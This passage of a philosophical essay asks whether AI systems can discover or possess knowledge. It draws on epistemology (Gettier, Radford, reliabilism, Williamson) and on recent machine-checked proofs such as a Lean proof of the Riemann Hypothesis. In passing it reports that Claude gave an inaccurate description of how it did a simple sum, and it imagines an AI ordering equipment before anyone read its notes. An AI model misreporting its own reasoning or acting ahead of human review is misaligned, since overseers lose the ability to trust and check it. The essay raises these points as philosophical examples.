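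Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother broke the problem into three parts: lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel to test different wings, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. Like LeConte, they studied birds, but they paid attention to how birds position their wings in a turn rather than how much they weigh. They used their theory to decide which facts mattered and which experiments to do.

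Felin and Holweg contrast this with an imaginary language model trained in 1633 on everything written by then. Most of those texts put the earth at the center of the universe, so the model's answers would have contradicted Galileo, and it couldn't have used a telescope to check them.

Silver and Sutton make almost the same argument as Felin and Holweg. They point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and that only contact with reality could have corrected it. But Silver and Sutton conclude that AI should run experiments, whereas Felin and Holweg conclude that AI can't produce new knowledge except by a fluke. The example of 1633 supports the first conclusion better, because it shows only what happens to a system that does nothing but read.

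The example of flight also doesn't show that anyone needs to believe more than the evidence supports. Suppose an inventor has a credence of 0.05 that flight is possible, experiments would cost 10, and success would be worth 1,000. The expected gain is 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40, so the experiments are worth doing even though she thinks they will probably fail. A person may need more conviction to keep going after years of failure and ridicule, but a machine might not. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a favorable case, and that it is hard to tell in advance which unpopular beliefs are delusions.

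Their claim that AI can't solve new problems has become hard to defend. They cited François Chollet's ARC puzzles as evidence, but leading models have since improved greatly on an interactive version. AI systems have also begun to solve open problems in mathematics. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs a computer can check, solved a problem about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians later found published results that used similar methods, so the proof may have been a new combination of known ideas, as many human proofs are.

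Felin and Holweg could make a narrower claim, that choosing which problem to solve is harder than solving it. Erdős, not a machine, asked the question about factorials. Mathematics also differs from flight because a proof doesn't depend on new measurements, whereas people studying flight had to decide what to measure, such as how much birds weigh or how they turn. Felin and Holweg also acknowledge that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they now consider unique to people. A fairer test of their view would be to give an AI system a laboratory, a budget and a goal that most experts consider hopeless, and see which experiments it chose to run first.

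## Can a system know things without believing as humans do?

Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge as a kind of belief. On the standard analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows a claim if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. If that is right, a machine without beliefs knows nothing, however reliable it is. AlphaZero, if it had no beliefs, would have known nothing about chess, even though grandmasters learned new ideas from it.

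Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. For example, someone may look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and form a true belief about the time. The belief seems justified, but it is true only by luck. Cases like this suggest that knowledge requires something more than justified true belief. They don't suggest that knowledge is possible without belief, so they don't support the claim that a machine without beliefs can know things.

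There are several ways to respond, and they give different results for three cases:

- A thermometer outside a kitchen window reads 12°C, and the temperature is 12°C.
- A language model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and gives the same answer however anyone words the question.
- A computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof that no human has followed.

### A looser sense of "belief"

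One response keeps the traditional analysis of knowledge and counts any state as a belief if it fills a coarse version of belief's role. A language model that uses the fact about Canberra in its answers, plans and inferences would then believe it, and could know it if the belief were also justified.

A thermometer's reading doesn't work like a belief in reasoning, because it never combines with another state to produce a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* describes a slightly more complicated, living example. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downward, so bacteria that swim toward it move away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. Dretske's theory implies that the magnets represent the direction of safer water. But he denied that the bacteria have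 full beliefs, because they don't learn by association and have no integrated set of representations to guide them. He thought that how rich such a set must be was mostly a question about words. If so, whether some simple machines know anything may also depend mostly on how we use the word "know".

In the third case, the stored proof, like a book, has no beliefs, and the program that checks it only accepts or rejects it. The AI that found the proof is a better candidate for having beliefs. People can also believe the theorem because the computer accepted the proof, so they can meet the belief condition for knowing it.

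### The hesitant examinee

Another response is to deny that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford did so in 1966 with the example of Jean, a French Canadian who is sure he has never learned any English history. When a friend quizzes him, he thinks he is only guessing, but he gets some answers right, including the year Elizabeth I died, 1603. He had once learned these dates and forgotten that he had. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date without believing it.

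Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) point out in *Knowing That P without Believing That P* that most epistemologists think knowledge requires belief but rarely argue for it. They tested the idea by describing a set of similar cases to non-philosophers. In one, Kate has studied hard for a history exam, but her mind goes blank on the last question, which asks when Elizabeth died. With time running out, she writes "1603", thinking it is a guess. Most people asked whether Kate knew the date said yes, but only a minority of those asked whether she believed it said yes.

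David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that the question about belief was ambiguous. Kate has no occurrent belief about the date, but she may still have a standing one. When they worded the question to ask clearly about standing belief, people were much more willing to say that she had the belief. Wesley Buckwalter, Rose and John Turri distinguished "thin" belief, which is little more than storing information as true, from "thick" belief, which also involves something like endorsement or emotional commitment. They argued that knowledge requires only thin belief.

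These replies defend the belief condition by making it easier to meet. If Kate believes the date while she can't consciously recall it and thinks she is guessing, then belief doesn't require confidence, and a language model needs less to qualify as a believer. So both the experiments and the replies make it easier for a machine to have knowledge. However, such surveys show how people use the word "know", and people may use it loosely.

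If knowledge doesn't require belief, it must require something else, or a railway timetable would count as knowing when the trains leave. Jean's case suggests one replacement, which is to have learned the fact and kept the ability to produce it, as he did with the date. A language model that learned about Canberra in training meets this condition, while a thermometer doesn't because it has learned nothing. The proposal also fits models that play characters. When Llama played Darwin after light training, it often asserted a false claim and then gave it up under challenge, so it may have known the truth all along. An AI that works out a proof for itself could also know the theorem, because it used abilities it had learned, unlike the program that checks the proof, which has learned nothing.

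### Is a reliable process enough?

Reliabilism, a theory of justification, seems well suited to machines. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. In the simplest reliabilist theory of knowledge, to know something is to have a true belief that comes from such a process. The believer doesn't need to be able to explain the process. For example, Claude wrongly described how it had added 36 and 59, but a reliabilist could still say it knew the answer was 95, provided it had beliefs.

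That last condition matters because Goldman's theory is about which *beliefs* are justified. The thermometer is reliable but believes nothing, so it knows nothing. In 1973 David Armstrong compared some human knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer, because laws of nature can connect a person's belief to the fact it is about, just as they connect the reading to the temperature. But he was explaining how beliefs can be knowledge, and did not claim that thermometers know anything.

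Keith Lehrer argued against reliabilism with the example of Mr. Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. One day he thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks so and has never checked whether such thoughts are accurate. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature. If Lehrer is right, a language model with true and reliably produced beliefs could still lack knowledge, unless it had some reason to trust its own answers. Its record on earlier questions might be such a reason.

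It is also hard to say which process a belief comes from. Suppose a language model correctly answers 99% of questions about capital cities, but 60% of questions about the mayors of small towns. The process behind its answer about Canberra is 99% reliable if we describe it as "answering questions about capitals", but 79.5% reliable if we describe it as "answering questions about places" and half the questions are of each type. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It affects people as well as machines, and reliabilists haven't agreed on a solution.

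### The machine as an instrument

Someone who thinks machines know nothing can still explain why they are so useful. A person who reads a thermometer can know that it is 12°C outside. The thermometer only has to be reliable, and the person needs a good reason to trust it. Similarly, a language model's user could learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if the model knew nothing. The user would find it harder to learn this way if the model often made mistakes that looked just like its correct answers.

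Recent mathematics is a difficult test of this view. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Some came with versions in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

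One of the results with a Lean proof was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career trying to prove the conjecture, found the manuscript impossible to read without AI help.

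Moshkovitz could still know that the conjecture is true without following the proof, but she would need good reason to think that the Lean code states the conjecture correctly and that the checker works. Programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. If two checkers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular faulty proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be one in a million.

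More checkers don't help if the code states the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The proof is now trivial (1 and 3, 3 and 5, and so on), and every checker will accept it. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit makes a related complaint about a later OpenAI result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles. He argues that OpenAI presented the result as part of the solution to a famous prize problem, although the official statement of the problem excludes this kind of proof.

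A Lean proof may also fail to match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If so, mathematicians can know that the result is true, but the code doesn't show that the written proof works.

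The clearest example came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers ran several independent checkers and confirmed that the code proved a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand every argument in it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). People have started working through it, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had posted a draft explanation by November 22, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)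 reports.

Philosophers have discussed proofs like this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko argued that their proof made mathematical knowledge partly empirical, because it depended on evidence that the computer had worked properly. He imagined Martians who accept theorems just because a genius called Simon says they are true. Lean's users are in a better position than the Martians, since they can study the checker, test it and write another. But like the Martians, they can know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

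The instrument view works well for these cases as long as somebody eventually looks at the result. It is less convincing when a machine acts on its own. Suppose an AI system runs experiments, discovers that a compound is unstable above 40°C, and orders a refrigerator before anyone has read its notes. On the instrument view, nobody yet knows that the compound is unstable, but the most natural explanation of the order is that the system knew.

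### Putting knowledge first

Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that philosophers should stop trying to define knowledge in terms of belief. He described knowing as the most general "factive" mental state, meaning one that someone can be in only toward truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained yesterday are both ways of knowing. Williamson instead explained belief in terms of knowledge, proposing that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. His account does not imply that people know things they don't believe.

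He defended the importance of knowledge with the example of a burglar who spends all night searching a house for a diamond, despite the risk of getting caught. If the burglar knows that the diamond is in the house, his persistence makes sense. If he believes it only because someone told him, falsely, that the diamond is under the bed, he will probably give up after looking there, even if it is somewhere else in the house. So knowledge can sometimes explain what people do better than true belief can.

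The AI system that ordered a refrigerator might deserve the same kind of explanation. But persistence alone doesn't prove knowledge, because language models that learned false claims from synthetic documents often persisted in them too, and nobody can know something false. If Williamson is right, a probe alone can't show whether a model knows something, because that depends partly on the world outside the model.

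On this view, the thermometer knows nothing because it has no mental states. Mathematicians can know a theorem by relying on a checker. It is harder to say whether the OpenAI model that found the proof knows the theorem, since it also wrote the three manuscripts that the company withdrew. The model would have a better claim to knowledge if it had run the checker itself and would have abandoned the proof if the checker had rejected it. A drawback of putting knowledge first is that it gives no separate list of conditions for testing a new kind of machine.

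### When does the machine's design matter?

The human design matters most to someone who thinks knowledge requires belief and who defines belief by the details of human psychology. On that view, a machine that discovered a cure for a disease through an entirely different process would know nothing about the cure. The design matters much less under a coarser definition of belief.

Dropping the belief condition makes the human design even less important. If knowing something only requires learning it and keeping the ability to use it, how the machine stores it is irrelevant. Reliabilism also requires nothing of the design beyond what belief itself requires. But examining the design can help people judge whether a machine will remain reliable in new situations. For example, the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly relied on shortcuts that were of little use for calculating forces.

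Williamson's theory leaves the question open, because it doesn't specify what a machine needs to have mental states. The instrument view seems to make a machine's design irrelevant, since it treats the human user as the knower in every case. But its defenders would have to explain what makes a machine an instrument and a person a knower. If they said the machine lacked some part of the human design, they would have to reconsider once engineers built a machine with that part.
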